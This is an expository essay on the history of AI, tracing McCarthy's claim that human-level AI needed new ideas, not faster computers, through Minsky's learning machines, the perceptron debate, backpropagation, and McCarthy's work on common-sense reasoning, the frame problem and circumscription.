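# The claim that human-level AI was waiting for new ideas, not faster computers

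## What did AI's founders say about ideas and computer speed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a field of research in the mid-1950s. Several of its founders held that the main obstacle to building a machine as intelligent as a person was not knowing how to program it, and that computer speed and memory mattered much less. John McCarthy, who named the field, defended this view for half a century, and late in life he added that the computers of the 1970s would have been fast enough. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that AI needed more powerful hardware because the computers of the time were far less powerful than the brain. The disagreement matters for whether trends in computing can be used to forecast AI, and for how quickly AI might advance after a discovery.

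### The people, their machines and some terms

McCarthy (1927–2011) was a mathematician whose interest in thinking machines *John McCarthy* (Nilsson, 2012) traces to a symposium on the brain and behavior that he attended at Caltech in 1948. At Princeton he met Marvin Minsky, another mathematics student, who had already built a small machine that learned. In 1955 they proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, together with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed the IBM 701 computer. The workshop took place in 1956, and historians usually date the field from it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came for only a few days, but they brought a program that proved theorems in logic, and fifty years later McCarthy, in *The Dartmouth Workshop*, remembered them as the stars of the show. McCarthy and Minsky later started an AI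 project together at MIT. In 1962 McCarthy left for Stanford, where he founded a second AI laboratory.

In the late 1950s, they used an IBM 704 at MIT. Muehlhauser (2016) notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster. At Stanford, McCarthy had a PDP-1 and then a PDP-6, which his laboratory later expanded into a PDP-10. In 1974, computers used for AI research commonly had 262,144 words of main memory at 36 bits each, a little over one megabyte.

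Limited computing power did hold back some early AI work. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), McCarthy recalls a Stanford program that proved the first player wins the board game kalah if each pit starts with three stones. The program's results suggested the same for four, five and six stones, but the PDP-1 computer was not powerful enough to prove it.

*Human-level AI*, as McCarthy (2007) uses the term in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, means a program that solves problems and achieves goals in the world as well as people do. A *representation* is the form in which a program stores facts, such as sentences of logic, if-then rules or learned numbers. A *neural network* is a program made of many simple connected units. Learning sets the strength of each connection, a number called a *parameter*.

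Engineers measure computer speed in *MIPS*, millions of instructions per second. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A learned system's *training compute* is the total arithmetic used to produce it, and its *inference compute* is the arithmetic used each time it runs. A method has high *algorithmic efficiency* if it needs little compute to reach a fixed level of performance. When McCarthy called old computers fast enough, he meant fast enough to run a finished program, so his claim was about inference compute.

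### Turing, Dartmouth and the first disagreements

A theorem supported the founders' confidence. In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that could imitate any other machine, given the right program and enough memory. If the brain is a kind of machine, a computer can in principle do what it does, without any special device for thinking. But the theorem doesn't limit how long the imitation takes or provide the program.

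Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, took up both gaps. The difficulty, he thought, was mainly one of programming. His test was the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, and he would have been surprised if it took more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage, or about 125 megabytes. Engineers could already manage 10⁷. He saw probably no need to make the machines any faster. Then he worked out the labor. He himself produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years might do the job:

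60 people × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

That assumed they threw nothing away. Turing wanted a quicker method and proposed teaching a machine as one teaches a child. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers with 10⁹ digits of storage would play the imitation game well. That typical 1974 research machine had a main memory of 9.4 million binary digits, close to what Turing had called practicable in 1950 and about a hundredth of what he thought might be necessary.

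McCarthy credited Turing with being the first to understand that programming was the main way to AI. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) also emphasized programming, under the first of its seven headings, "Automatic Computers." It conceded that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but said the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have." This is a good deal weaker than what McCarthy said in 2007, because it treats programming as the bigger obstacle but leaves open that the limits of the machines might also have been enough to prevent success.

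Part of the reasoning appears under the proposal's fourth heading, which calls for a theory that would rule out inefficient methods, such as solving a well-defined problem by trying every possible answer in order. A chess program that examined every line of play, for example, would have more positions to check than any computer could get through. At the time of the workshop, McCarthy came up with the alpha-beta procedure, which lets a program skip many of them. If a move lets the opponent capture the queen, the program drops that move without examining the opponent's other replies. By McCarthy's estimate, a program without the procedure may examine a million positions to get a result it could have gotten from a thousand. The procedure could therefore help as much as a thousandfold increase in computer speed.

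Nothing in the proposal suggests that such ideas would take long to find. It asked for ten men for two months and predicted a significant advance on at least one of its problems. McCarthy told the Computer History Museum that his hopes for that summer had been "very much over optimistic."

By 1961 the signatories no longer agreed about hardware. Muehlhauser quotes at length from a panel discussion that year in which Minsky and Shannon both spoke. Minsky went further than the proposal had, saying it was still possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704 "could be as intelligent as man in fairly broad areas" if it had a larger memory. He was ready to bet that a properly programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, called these nice bets and asked how long he would have to wait to collect.

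Shannon thought that AI lacked both the right machine and the understanding to build it, and that the understanding was the harder part. He accepted Turing's theorem with two caveats. One machine imitating another usually runs much more slowly, and the programmer must be able to describe the original exactly, which nobody could do for the brain. He suspected that efficient machines for recognizing patterns or translating languages "may require a different type of computer than any we have today," one in which groups of components work together and no single component has an identifiable job. Designing it might take very penetrating insight, but if someone had that insight, he expected the hardware to be available within years. In 1963 he estimated that the brain had some ten billion neurons, while the simulated networks of the day had a few thousand, and added that even with ten billion circuit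 elements nobody would know how to connect them.

Simon differed over dates. In a 1957 talk, published the next year with Newell as co-author, he said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that their range would match that of the human mind "in a visible future." He predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser points out that the context softens this, since Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs. Still, Simon was describing steady progress from programs he already had, and neither forecast leaves much room for a new fundamental discovery.

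### McCarthy from 1974 to 2007

McCarthy seems to have shared some of that early optimism. The New York Times' *John McCarthy, Pioneer in Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 84* (2011) reports that his Stanford laboratory originally aimed to build a working artificial intelligence within a decade, and Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy's expectations in those years resembled Simon's and Minsky's. It was normal to put a date on human-level AI. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27 percent expected it within twenty years, 32 percent in twenty to fifty years, and 42 percent later than that.

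By 1974, when the laboratory's decade ended, McCarthy had stopped giving dates. Writing for general readers that year, he said nobody could estimate how far off human-level programs were, because conceptual breakthroughs were almost certainly needed before anyone could say which programs to write. He regretted that AI research had not reached the stage where faster computers alone would bring large advances. But he expected that once a machine was as intelligent as a person, more speed and memory would be enough to make it much more intelligent.

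In *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1975) repeated the point about dates to a meeting concerned with support from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He said that no one understood intelligence well enough to define a development program that would probably produce high general intelligence "in a specific time." He compared the difficulty to that of building an artificial animal out of DNA that would have chosen properties and breed true. He thought a planned development effort could probably produce computer vision good enough to be useful in factories or cars, but not vision as good as a human's. A year later, he defended the priority of ideas against Moravec in written comments on one of Moravec's essays.

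McCarthy (2004) held the same view nearly thirty years later. In slides for a talk on March 23, 2004, he asked whether more of the same would produce human-level AI, such as the next factor of 1,000 in computer speed, more axioms of the same kind in CYC (a large hand-built collection of common-sense facts), or bigger neural networks. He answered "No" and said the field most likely needed fundamental new ideas. His estimate of when human-level AI would come was "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." If computer speed doubles every two years, a factor of 1,000 takes twenty years, so he was in effect denying that speed alone would produce human-level AI by 2024. He also dismissed the idea, which he attributed to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, that AI performance itself doubles every two years.

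The claim about the 1970s comes from McCarthy's question-and-answer article for laymen, whose definition of human-level AI appears above. He wrote that some people think AI needs much faster computers as well as new ideas, but he thought the computers of thirty years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them." The article's date, November 12, 2007, would put those computers in 1977, but it is the date of a revision. He may have written the sentence for an earlier version, with somewhat older computers in mind, so "the 1970s" is about as precise as one can be.

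McCarthy supported this claim in the same article by comparing programs with people. The psychologist Arthur Jensen had suggested that all normal humans have the same intellectual mechanisms and differ only in quantity, which McCarthy took to mean things like speed and short-term memory. He thought computer programs had plenty of speed and memory, but only the intellectual mechanisms that their designers understood well enough to put in. The programs of 2007 had some abilities that children do not develop until their teens, but lacked others that two-year-olds have. If the programs had lacked only speed, they should have been slow at everything.

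McCarthy drew from this the general rule that whenever people outdo computers at a task, or computers need a great deal of computation to keep up, the designers have failed to understand how to do the task efficiently. Under this rule, both a failure and a success that took a lot of hardware show missing understanding, so it is hard to imagine a result that he would have counted in favor of faster machines. The rule also assumes that people don't use a great deal of computation themselves, whereas Moravec's case began from the premise that they do.

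### How many Einsteins?

McCarthy had a joke about what AI needed and how long it would take, and its numbers vary between tellings. In the oldest version Muehlhauser found, from a 1977 article, McCarthy says that AI needs conceptual breakthroughs, in the form of 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 Manhattan Projects, and that "you want the Einsteins first." He believed it would take "five to 500 years." A 1978 article gives the same range for domestic robots. In a 1981 article, Minsky quotes McCarthy as having told a reporter four to 400 years.

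The New York Times obituary gives the recipe as 1.8 Einsteins and one-tenth of the Manhattan Project's resources. BBVA OpenMind's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* lists the most scientists, adding two Maxwells and five Faradays to the 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 Manhattan Projects. It dates the remark to 1978 and cites no source. McCarthy may well have varied the joke. The 1977 wording is the best supported, because it is the earliest and appears in a direct quotation. It is also the only one of these versions that puts the ingredients in order. McCarthy was saying that three-tenths of the Manhattan Project, still a very large engineering effort, would be wasted if it came before the ideas.

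Johnson (1984) records a more sober version in *Machinery of the Mind*. McCarthy told him at a convention that year that somebody might have a really brilliant idea any day, and that perhaps "all we lack is one Einstein." But McCarthy thought it more likely that AI was a difficult science, like genetics, and could take just as long. Johnson estimates that genetics took about a century to get from Mendel's peas to the double helix.

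The time range in the joke was five to 500 years in both 1977 and 2004, so the earliest date had moved from 1982 to 2009 while the estimate stayed the same. A range that wide is unlikely to turn out wrong, so it deserves some suspicion as a forecast, though it was a fair way for him to admit that he did not know.

### What Minsky said about hardware

Minsky said less than McCarthy about computer speed, but in the essay *Smart Machines* (Minsky, 1996) he wrote that computers were by then "powerful enough to simulate such artificial minds," provided that someone described the minds clearly enough for programmers to program them. McCarthy held a similar opinion about machines some twenty years older. Minsky also gave hardware more credit than McCarthy usually did, writing in the same essay that AI really began to grow only in the 1960s, when faster machines and larger memories arrived.

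Marvin Minsky wrote that there were already lots of good ideas about smart machines, but that almost no one had thought enough about how to put them together. He believed he had worked out much of the answer himself. When his book *The Emotion Machine* was new, he told *Discover* that with five good programmers he could probably build the design it describes in three to five years, and he did not mention needing a faster computer.

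In NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, an interview from November 2010, Minsky recalled that the founders had expected machines about as smart as a person within thirty or forty years. He still thought this "could have happened," and he blamed the loss of research jobs and of laboratories that supported long-term research. Asked when a true AI would come, he said that everything depended on the economy, whereas McCarthy would have said that it depended on somebody having an idea.

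### Four separate claims

These statements contain four claims, each of which can be true or false without the others, so "ideas matter more than hardware" is too coarse a summary. McCarthy made all four claims at one time or another.

- The *adequacy claim*: existing computers, or even decades-old ones, could run a human-level program if someone knew how to write it. In McCarthy's words of 2007, programs "have plenty of speed and memory."
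- The *missing-ideas claim*: the ideas AI has now would not give human-level AI at any computer speed. McCarthy wrote in *The Dartmouth Workshop* that "new ideas are still required for the breakthrough."
- The *bottleneck claim*: the discovery of ideas sets the pace of AI research, and the supply of computing power does not. In his 1975 memorandum McCarthy called progress in theory disappointingly slow and blamed "wrong or inadequate methodological ideas."
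- The *timing claim*: because the missing ideas are unknown, nobody can say when human-level AI will come. With new ideas, he told the Computer History Museum, "you don't know when somebody's going to come up with it."

In 1950 Turing thought that machines needed more storage but probably no more speed, and that the programming was a job whose length could be estimated in working years. He did not claim that new ideas were missing. Half a century later McCarthy mentioned a few people who still thought this way and expected to reach human-level AI by writing many more programs of the existing kind and compiling vast stores of facts. Shannon, by contrast, thought that deep insights were missing and that the computers of his day were probably the wrong sort of machine. The Dartmouth proposal names programming, rather than machine capacity, as the main obstacle, but expressly leaves open whether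 existing computers were adequate.

The adequacy claim could be true and the bottleneck claim false, and this is the easiest distinction to miss. Even if a computer of 1977 could have run a human-level program, researchers might have needed vastly faster machines to find it, either because they had to try thousands of failures first or because the only practical way to get such a program was to have a computer learn it. McCarthy knew how much researchers depend on their machines. In the late 1950s he proposed timesharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. He told the museum he did so because people working in AI want to sit at a terminal, see what the program does and improve it. So his bottleneck claim is best read as one of degree. Better access to computers helped a great deal, but he did not think more speed would make up for not knowing what to write.

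McCarthy presented the timing claim as a consequence of the missing-ideas claim. In his 2007 article, he wrote that most AI researchers believe new fundamental ideas are necessary and that "therefore it cannot be predicted when human-level intelligence will be achieved." That inference is too strong. People who don't know what the next discoveries will be can still have evidence about how often discoveries come, how many people are looking for them and how fast the research tools improve. Such evidence supports a rough forecast, as McCarthy partly conceded when he compared AI with genetics and its hundred years. The date can also be unpredictable when no ideas are missing. By 2010 Minsky thought he knew roughly how to build a machine with human-level intelligence, but he could not give a date because he could not know whether anyone would pay for it.

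## Why did they turn away from machines that learn?

Rather than write a billion digits of program by hand, Turing proposed to build a machine that people could teach. Minsky started out with such a machine, and McCarthy's first theory of intelligence was also about learning. By 1961 both had come to think that learning could do little until a person had designed the machine's representation, so the missing ideas they looked for were better ways to write knowledge down.

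### Minsky's forty-unit machine

Minsky designed his learning machine around 1949, as a student at Harvard, to test a theory inspired by the psychologist B. F. Skinner's work on reward. In *Building my randomly wired neural network machine*, Minsky says that the Air Force provided a few thousand dollars in the summer of 1951, and that Dean Edmonds, a physics student who knew more about electronics than Minsky did, helped him build the machine. They called it SNARC, short for Stochastic Neural Analogue Reinforcement Computer.

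The machine was about as big as a grand piano and had forty units, which its builders wired together at random. Minsky explains how a unit worked in Web of Stories' *Show and tell*. A volume control set the probability, from zero to one, that a signal entering the unit would come out again. If the signal got through, a capacitor held a charge for a few seconds, recording that the unit had fired. An operator who liked what the machine had just done pressed a button, and a motor pulled a chain that ran to all forty controls. A clutch engaged only on the units that had recently fired, and how far each of their controls turned depended on how long ago the unit had fired.

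The machine learned to run a maze copied from one of Shannon's. *The Scientist* describes its signals as simulated rats, which made fewer wrong turns as the machine came to favor the paths that led toward the finish. But it learned slowly and could not learn some things. Minsky ran some experiments and decided that the theory "wasn't good enough." He says in *Learning machine theories after SNARC* that his doctoral thesis was about smarter machines that would predict what would happen and compare the predictions.

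A machine with forty units is a very small test of a theory of learning. In these recollections, Minsky blames the theory and does not discuss whether a far larger machine of the same kind would have done better.

### McCarthy's rule: first be told, then learn

McCarthy (1989), in *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an early approach that he abandoned. He had pictured the brain as an automaton, a device that moves between a limited number of internal states, connected to an environment that was also an automaton. Because the brain does not know which environment it is in, he assigned probabilities to a set of possible environments and used information theory to measure how much the brain had learned. He never tried to publish this because he couldn't see how to express a specific fact about the real world in terms of a set of possible environments. By the fall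 of 1957 he was convinced that AI should represent facts as sentences of logic.

McCarthy gave his reasons in 1958, in *Programs with Common Sense*. He wrote that the ultimate aim was still a program that learns from experience as well as people do. It was already easy to make a machine learn the kinds of change its programmer had anticipated. Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM, for example, adjusted how much weight it gave to different features of a position. But no existing or proposed scheme could discover something as abstract as "the opposition" in checkers. McCarthy argued that a machine most likely has to be able to represent an abstraction in some fairly simple way before it can discover it.

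The one known method for learning any behavior was to generate behaviors and try them out. They could be represented as neural networks, Turing machines or ordinary computer programs. McCarthy saw two difficulties. Interesting behaviors are extremely rare among the possible ones and, more important, a small, sensible change in behavior does not correspond to a small change in the network or program. He compared this to describing a human body by blueprints and then altering the blueprints at random, which would usually produce a wart or parts that failed to meet. He admitted that genes avoid this problem and that it was very difficult to see how. The admission is awkward for his argument, because it means at least one process of blind variation had produced intelligence from a representation nobody designed.

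McCarthy concluded that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it. He proposed a program, the advice taker, that would accept statements in a formal language and deduce their more immediate consequences. Someone could then improve its behavior by telling it things, without knowing how it worked inside. In the discussion printed with the paper, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said that the paper belonged in a journal of half-baked ideas. Thirty years later, McCarthy still considered the advice taker far from realizable.

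In his 1974 article for general readers, he repeated, almost unchanged, the rule that a program can generally learn for itself only what it could be told. A chess player who hears about smothered mates, in which a king's own pieces block its escape, can use the information right away. To improve a chess program in the same way, a programmer had to understand the program in detail and change it in several places, as if "human education were done by brain surgeons reconnecting nerve cells." Programs could easily learn the best value of a number, such as how many pawns a queen is worth, because the programmer had already isolated that number.

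The rule is hard to dispute if it means only that a machine cannot learn what it has no way to store. McCarthy needed a stronger version, that the machine must store what it learns in a form simple enough for a person to state. That version was doubtful even in 1958, because people recognize faces they could never describe well enough for a stranger to pick out.

### Which decision deserves the credit?

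Minsky had a different objection, about feedback. A chess player makes many decisions in a game and gets one result at the end. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Minsky called the difficulty of dividing praise or blame among those decisions the *credit-assignment problem*, and complained that many people working on random neural networks didn't feel its urgency. A machine could give each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit, but that works only if the decisions are nearly independent, and a machine built that way can't solve hard problems. If the decisions depend on one another in layers, and the machine learns in steps small enough to be reliable, he expected the running times to become "fantastic."

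Minsky's cautionary example was a program by R. M. Friedberg that was meant to learn to write programs. It generated 64 random instructions for a very simple simulated computer, ran them, and checked whether they did some elementary job, such as combining two bits. After a success, it became more likely to use the same instructions in the same places again. It solved a few extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky's explanation was that credit belongs to groups of instructions that work together, and the program had no way to recognize such groups.

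As a remedy, he favored breaking a task into subgoals, so that the machine gets feedback on each one, and training it on problems of gradually increasing difficulty. Both require someone to understand the structure of the task. He was not convinced that learning by small statistical adjustments should play a central role in models of intelligence.

### What a perceptron can't do

The best-known learning machine of the time was the perceptron, developed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. It makes a yes-or-no decision about a picture in four steps:

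1. A set of detectors each look at some part of the picture and report 1 or 0.
2. The machine multiplies each report by a number, the detector's *weight*.
3. It adds up the results.
4. It answers yes if the total is greater than another number, the *threshold*.

*Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) illustrates this with a seesaw that has seven places for pebbles. The weights are −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the threshold is 0. With pebbles on the first and sixth places, the total is −3 + 2 = −1, so the perceptron correctly predicts that the seesaw will not tip to the right. The perceptron learns by adjusting its weights and threshold after mistakes, while its detectors stay the same. If some setting of the weights gives the right answer in every case, Rosenblatt's procedure is guaranteed to find one.

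Some simple tasks have no such setting. One is *exclusive-or*, which outputs yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose each detector receives one input, and call the weights a and b and the threshold t.

| First input | Second input | Right answer | Total | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | yes | a | a > t |
| 0 | 1 | yes | b | b > t |
| 1 | 1 | no | a + b | a + b ≤ t |

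The two middle rows require a + b to be greater than 2t. The first row requires t to be zero or more, so 2t is at least as large as t, and a + b must be greater than t. But the last row requires a + b not to be greater than t. No values of a, b and t satisfy all four rows, so more training or a faster computer will not help.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit outputs 1 if at least one input is on, and another outputs 1 if both are. A final unit subtracts the second output from the first and applies a threshold of one half, which computes exclusive-or. A person can work this out quickly, but in the 1960s nobody had a good general procedure for a machine to learn what its middle units should do. This is the credit-assignment problem again, because the only feedback is that the final answer was wrong.

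Minsky and Papert proved much more general results. Exclusive-or is the smallest case of *parity*, the question of whether an odd number of inputs are on. They showed that for a perceptron to compute the parity of n inputs, at least one of its detectors must look at all n. The design was attractive because a perceptron could get its answer by combining small pieces of evidence, and a perceptron that computes parity doesn't work that way.

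They also considered whether a figure is *connected*, or in one piece. Their proof for detectors that each see only a small patch uses four long figures and resembles the table above. The first figure is in two pieces. Changing either its left end or its right end makes it connected, but changing both leaves it in two pieces. To get the first three figures right, the perceptron's total must rise above the threshold with either change alone. No detector is wide enough to see both ends, so with both changes the two increases add up, and the perceptron wrongly reports that the fourth figure is connected. Later in the book they extended the result to detectors that can look at points anywhere in the picture, as long as each one examines no more than a fixed number of points.

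These theorems do not cover networks with several layers of adjustable weights. The book's authors knew such networks were possible, since they defined a machine whose detectors are themselves simple perceptrons. Near the end, they gave their intuitive judgment that extending the perceptron to many layers would be sterile. They called confirming or rejecting this an important research problem, and allowed that someone might find a powerful learning theorem for such machines.

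Many readers mistook the opinion for a proven result. The lecture notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* describe the theorems as correct but the book's impact as out of proportion to what it claimed, and report that research on neural networks was almost abandoned for over a decade. Papert later retold the episode in *One AI or Many?* as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky were the huntsmen sent to kill Snow White. He wrote that they had demonstrated "something much less" than the death of neural networks.

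### Did small computers decide the matter?

Samuel's checkers program shows that a machine of the 1950s could learn something useful. It ran on an IBM 704 and scored a position by a weighted sum of features such as mobility, advancement and control of the center. To improve the weights, it first scored the current position directly. It then looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it found there and worked backward from them to a second, better-informed score for the current position. If the two scores differed, it adjusted the weights to bring the first closer to the second. It could therefore learn at every move without waiting for the end of the game, which largely got around the credit-assignment problem. In 1961 Minsky called it the outstanding example of a game-playing program that matched average human ability.

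But Samuel had chosen the features himself, and the program only had to learn how much each one mattered. Likewise, a perceptron only had to learn how much weight to give its fixed detectors. A small computer was enough for this. Learning the features themselves was still an unsolved problem, and for that the size of the computer mattered more than the founders usually acknowledged. McCarthy's point about the rarity of interesting behaviors and Minsky's about fantastic running times are both arguments that a search would take too long, but the time a search takes depends partly on the machine. Allen Newell, whom Minsky quoted, doubted that a program could learn from wins and losses alone "over available time scales."

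Researchers in 1960 also lacked a good procedure for training multilayer networks, the kind of missing idea the founders would have expected. They had the hardware to train one on a toy problem. The two-layer network for exclusive-or has only nine adjustable numbers. If training it takes 5,000 passes through the four cases, at about 100 arithmetic operations per case, the total is two million operations, or roughly three minutes on an IBM 704. But researchers could not have used the hardware of the time to find out what such a procedure would do in a network of millions of units.

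Money and authority played a part too. ARPA was the field's most important patron, and in their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, Minsky and Papert called the large amount of work on perceptrons "a serious deflection." They contrasted a "power" theory, in which progress comes from new kinds of computers or stronger general methods, with a "knowledge" theory, in which it comes from better ways of expressing and using what people know. They admitted the contrast was a caricature but plainly leaned toward knowledge, and guessed that fewer than a million statements would be enough to orient a powerful intelligence in the real world. In the same passage they expressed the same suspicion of mechanical theorem proving, which was much closer to McCarthy's approach than neural networks were, so they were doing more than attacking a rival camp.

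The sociologist Mikel Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, gives a mainly institutional explanation. According to the official history, Minsky and Papert showed that neural networks could make no further progress and that researchers had to abandon them. Specialists at the time, however, interpreted the proofs in quite different ways. Olazaran argues that the official reading won because symbolic AI, which relied on designed representations, was by then establishing itself, with its own leaders and its own system for distributing funds. This explains well how an opinion about multilayer networks came to be treated as a theorem, but it explains less about why the founders changed their own minds, since Minsky had given up on SNARC and McCarthy had settled on logic before there was a symbolic establishment to defend.

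### Learning in many layers

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized *backpropagation*, a procedure that several people had worked out earlier. It replaces the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that a slight change in any weight changes the output slightly. The computer runs an example through the network, measures the error, then works backward layer by layer, using calculus to find how much each weight contributed to the error. One backward pass does this for every weight, even if there are a million, and takes only a few times as much computation as running the network forward. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams demonstrated it on problems that included exclusive-or and small cases of parity.

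In an epilogue to the 1988 edition of their book, Minsky and Papert accepted that the procedure worked on these examples but doubted that it would scale. Backpropagation is a form of hill climbing, which means it repeatedly takes small steps that improve the result. Such methods can do well on small problems but become too slow to be useful or get stuck on large ones. Minsky and Papert thought a large system would need many smaller networks with specialized jobs, as in Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*.

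For a long time this looked like a reasonable bet. Bottou (2017), in his *Foreword* to a reissue of *Perceptrons*, recalls that neural network research died a second time after its revival in the 1980s and returned two decades later as deep learning. The 1969 theorems can't explain that second decline, because by then researchers were training networks to which the theorems did not apply. When researchers later used backpropagation to train far larger networks, with vastly more compute, the networks learned their own features and learned to recognize photographs, translate and write programs. The theorems still hold, but the guess about scale was wrong. Minsky kept his reservations. At a 2006 panel, according to notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006) in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, he objected to the "wrong idea" that knowledge will organize itself out of a lot of junk, although he also wanted more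 people to work on neural networks.

Language models have since reversed McCarthy's order. They first learn from enormous amounts of text, and a user can then tell them a new fact in an ordinary sentence and have them reason from it, much as he wanted from the advice taker. Nobody designed the way they store knowledge, and his comparison with brain surgery still fits attempts to correct a single fact by changing the weights directly.

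## Which ideas did McCarthy think were missing, and were they needed?

McCarthy's advice taker needed a language for the advice. For nearly fifty years after proposing it, he looked for ways to express in logic what most people know about things like birds, boats and other people, and to draw the conclusions a sensible person would. This work is his most definite account of what AI lacked.

### Problems with no fixed boundary

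McCarthy called the general difficulty the *common sense informatic situation*. A person who wants to get something done knows only some of the facts, uses concepts that may need changing, and can't say in advance which facts will matter. *From Here to Human-Level AI* contrasts this with a *bounded informatic situation*, in which someone has already decided what to take into account. For example, an astronomer who computes a comet's orbit from Newton's law of gravity leaves out the gas that escapes from the comet. If the gas turns out to matter, a person has to make a new theory. Adding probabilities doesn't help, because someone still has to choose the set of possibilities first.

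McCarthy thought almost all AI programs worked only in bounded situations. In his 2007 article for laymen, he gave the example of MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood. It did better than medical students and practicing doctors, provided its users observed its limits. MYCIN had representations of bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but none of patients, hospitals or death, so its users had to supply the common sense.

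McCarthy's favorite illustration was a physics exam question that asks how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The teacher expects students to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. But a student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, lower it on a string and measure the string, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. To grade these replies, the teacher has to know something about gravity, string, sunlight and janitors, and nobody could have listed all of those subjects beforehand.

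Many everyday concepts also have no exact definition. There is no fact about whether some rocks belong to Mount Everest, yet Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay certainly climbed it in 1953. McCarthy therefore thought that a program must be able to reach firm conclusions using vague concepts, and that trying to define them precisely was a waste of time.

### What stays the same when something changes

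In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the *frame problem*, which concerns what an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object gives it the new color, and moving an object puts it in the new place. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. A person would conclude that the object is now blue and in the garden. A program that reasons from the two rules can prove only that it is in the garden, because the rules leave open whether moving an object changes its color.

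The obvious fix is to add *frame axioms*, which state, for example, that moving an object doesn't change its color and painting it doesn't change its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so M actions and N properties require almost M × N axioms. A household robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties to track would need nearly 100,000 of them.

People seem to get by with one general rule, that everything stays as it was unless there is reason to think otherwise. Ordinary logic can't express this rule because it is *monotonic*, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. The programmer would have to list every exception in advance, such as an object changing color because someone moved it into a pot of paint. McCarthy wanted *nonmonotonic* reasoning, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion.

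McCarthy also needed it for two related problems. The *qualification problem* is that nobody can list everything an action requires. McCarthy pointed out that air travel requires wearing clothes, but a travel agent won't mention it. The *ramification problem* concerns an action's side effects. For example, when a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, a spoon inside the cup comes out too.

### Birds, penguins and circumscription

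McCarthy's method for nonmonotonic reasoning was circumscription. In *Circumscription*, he observed that people often have to jump to the conclusion that the only things with some property are the ones they can show to have it, and his method formalizes that jump.

In 1982 Minsky challenged the advocates of logic to express what people know about whether birds can fly. McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, answered with a set of rules about what is "abnormal." A shortened version goes like this:

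1. A thing can't fly unless it is abnormal in aspect 1.
2. Birds are abnormal in aspect 1.
3. A bird can fly unless it is abnormal in aspect 2.
4. Penguins are birds, and they are abnormal in aspect 2.
5. A penguin can't fly unless it is abnormal in aspect 3.

The aspects are only labels. They keep a bird that is unusual in one way from counting as unusual in every way.

In ordinary logic, these rules don't settle whether a canary can fly, since it might be abnormal in aspect 2 for some unknown reason. Circumscription adds the assumption that there are as few abnormalities as the rules permit. More exactly, it rules out a description of the world if another description that fits the rules has the same birds and penguins, lacks some of the first one's abnormalities and adds none.

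Nothing makes a stone abnormal, so a stone can't fly. A canary is a bird, which makes it abnormal in aspect 1 and cancels the presumption that things can't fly. Nothing makes it abnormal in aspect 2, so it can fly. A penguin is abnormal in aspect 2, which cancels the presumption that birds can fly, and because nothing makes it abnormal in aspect 3, it stays on the ground. The result is that a thing flies if and only if it is a bird and not a penguin:

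flies(x) ↔ bird(x) ∧ ¬penguin(x)

If the program is told only that Tweety is a bird, it has to assume that Tweety isn't a penguin. It can do this by letting circumscription also vary which things are penguins, since every penguin adds an abnormality. The program then concludes that Tweety flies. If it is later told that Tweety is a penguin, it withdraws that conclusion without anyone having to edit a rule.

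But somebody has to decide what the program may vary. Birds are abnormal too, in aspect 1, so if circumscription may also vary which things are birds, and nobody has mentioned a particular bird, the program will conclude that there are no birds. McCarthy proposed listing what to vary in a separate database of policies, an idea he called "admittedly somewhat unsatisfactory." In this example, a person still has to do much of the commonsense reasoning.

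Ties between abnormalities also caused trouble. Without rule 2, a bird could be abnormal either as a thing that flies or as a bird that doesn't, and the program could not determine which. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that a similar tie makes a simple use of circumscription fail on the frame problem. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. Normally, loaded guns stay loaded and living people stay alive. One of these presumptions must fail, but circumscription provides no basis for preferring the victim's death over the gun unloading itself during the wait.

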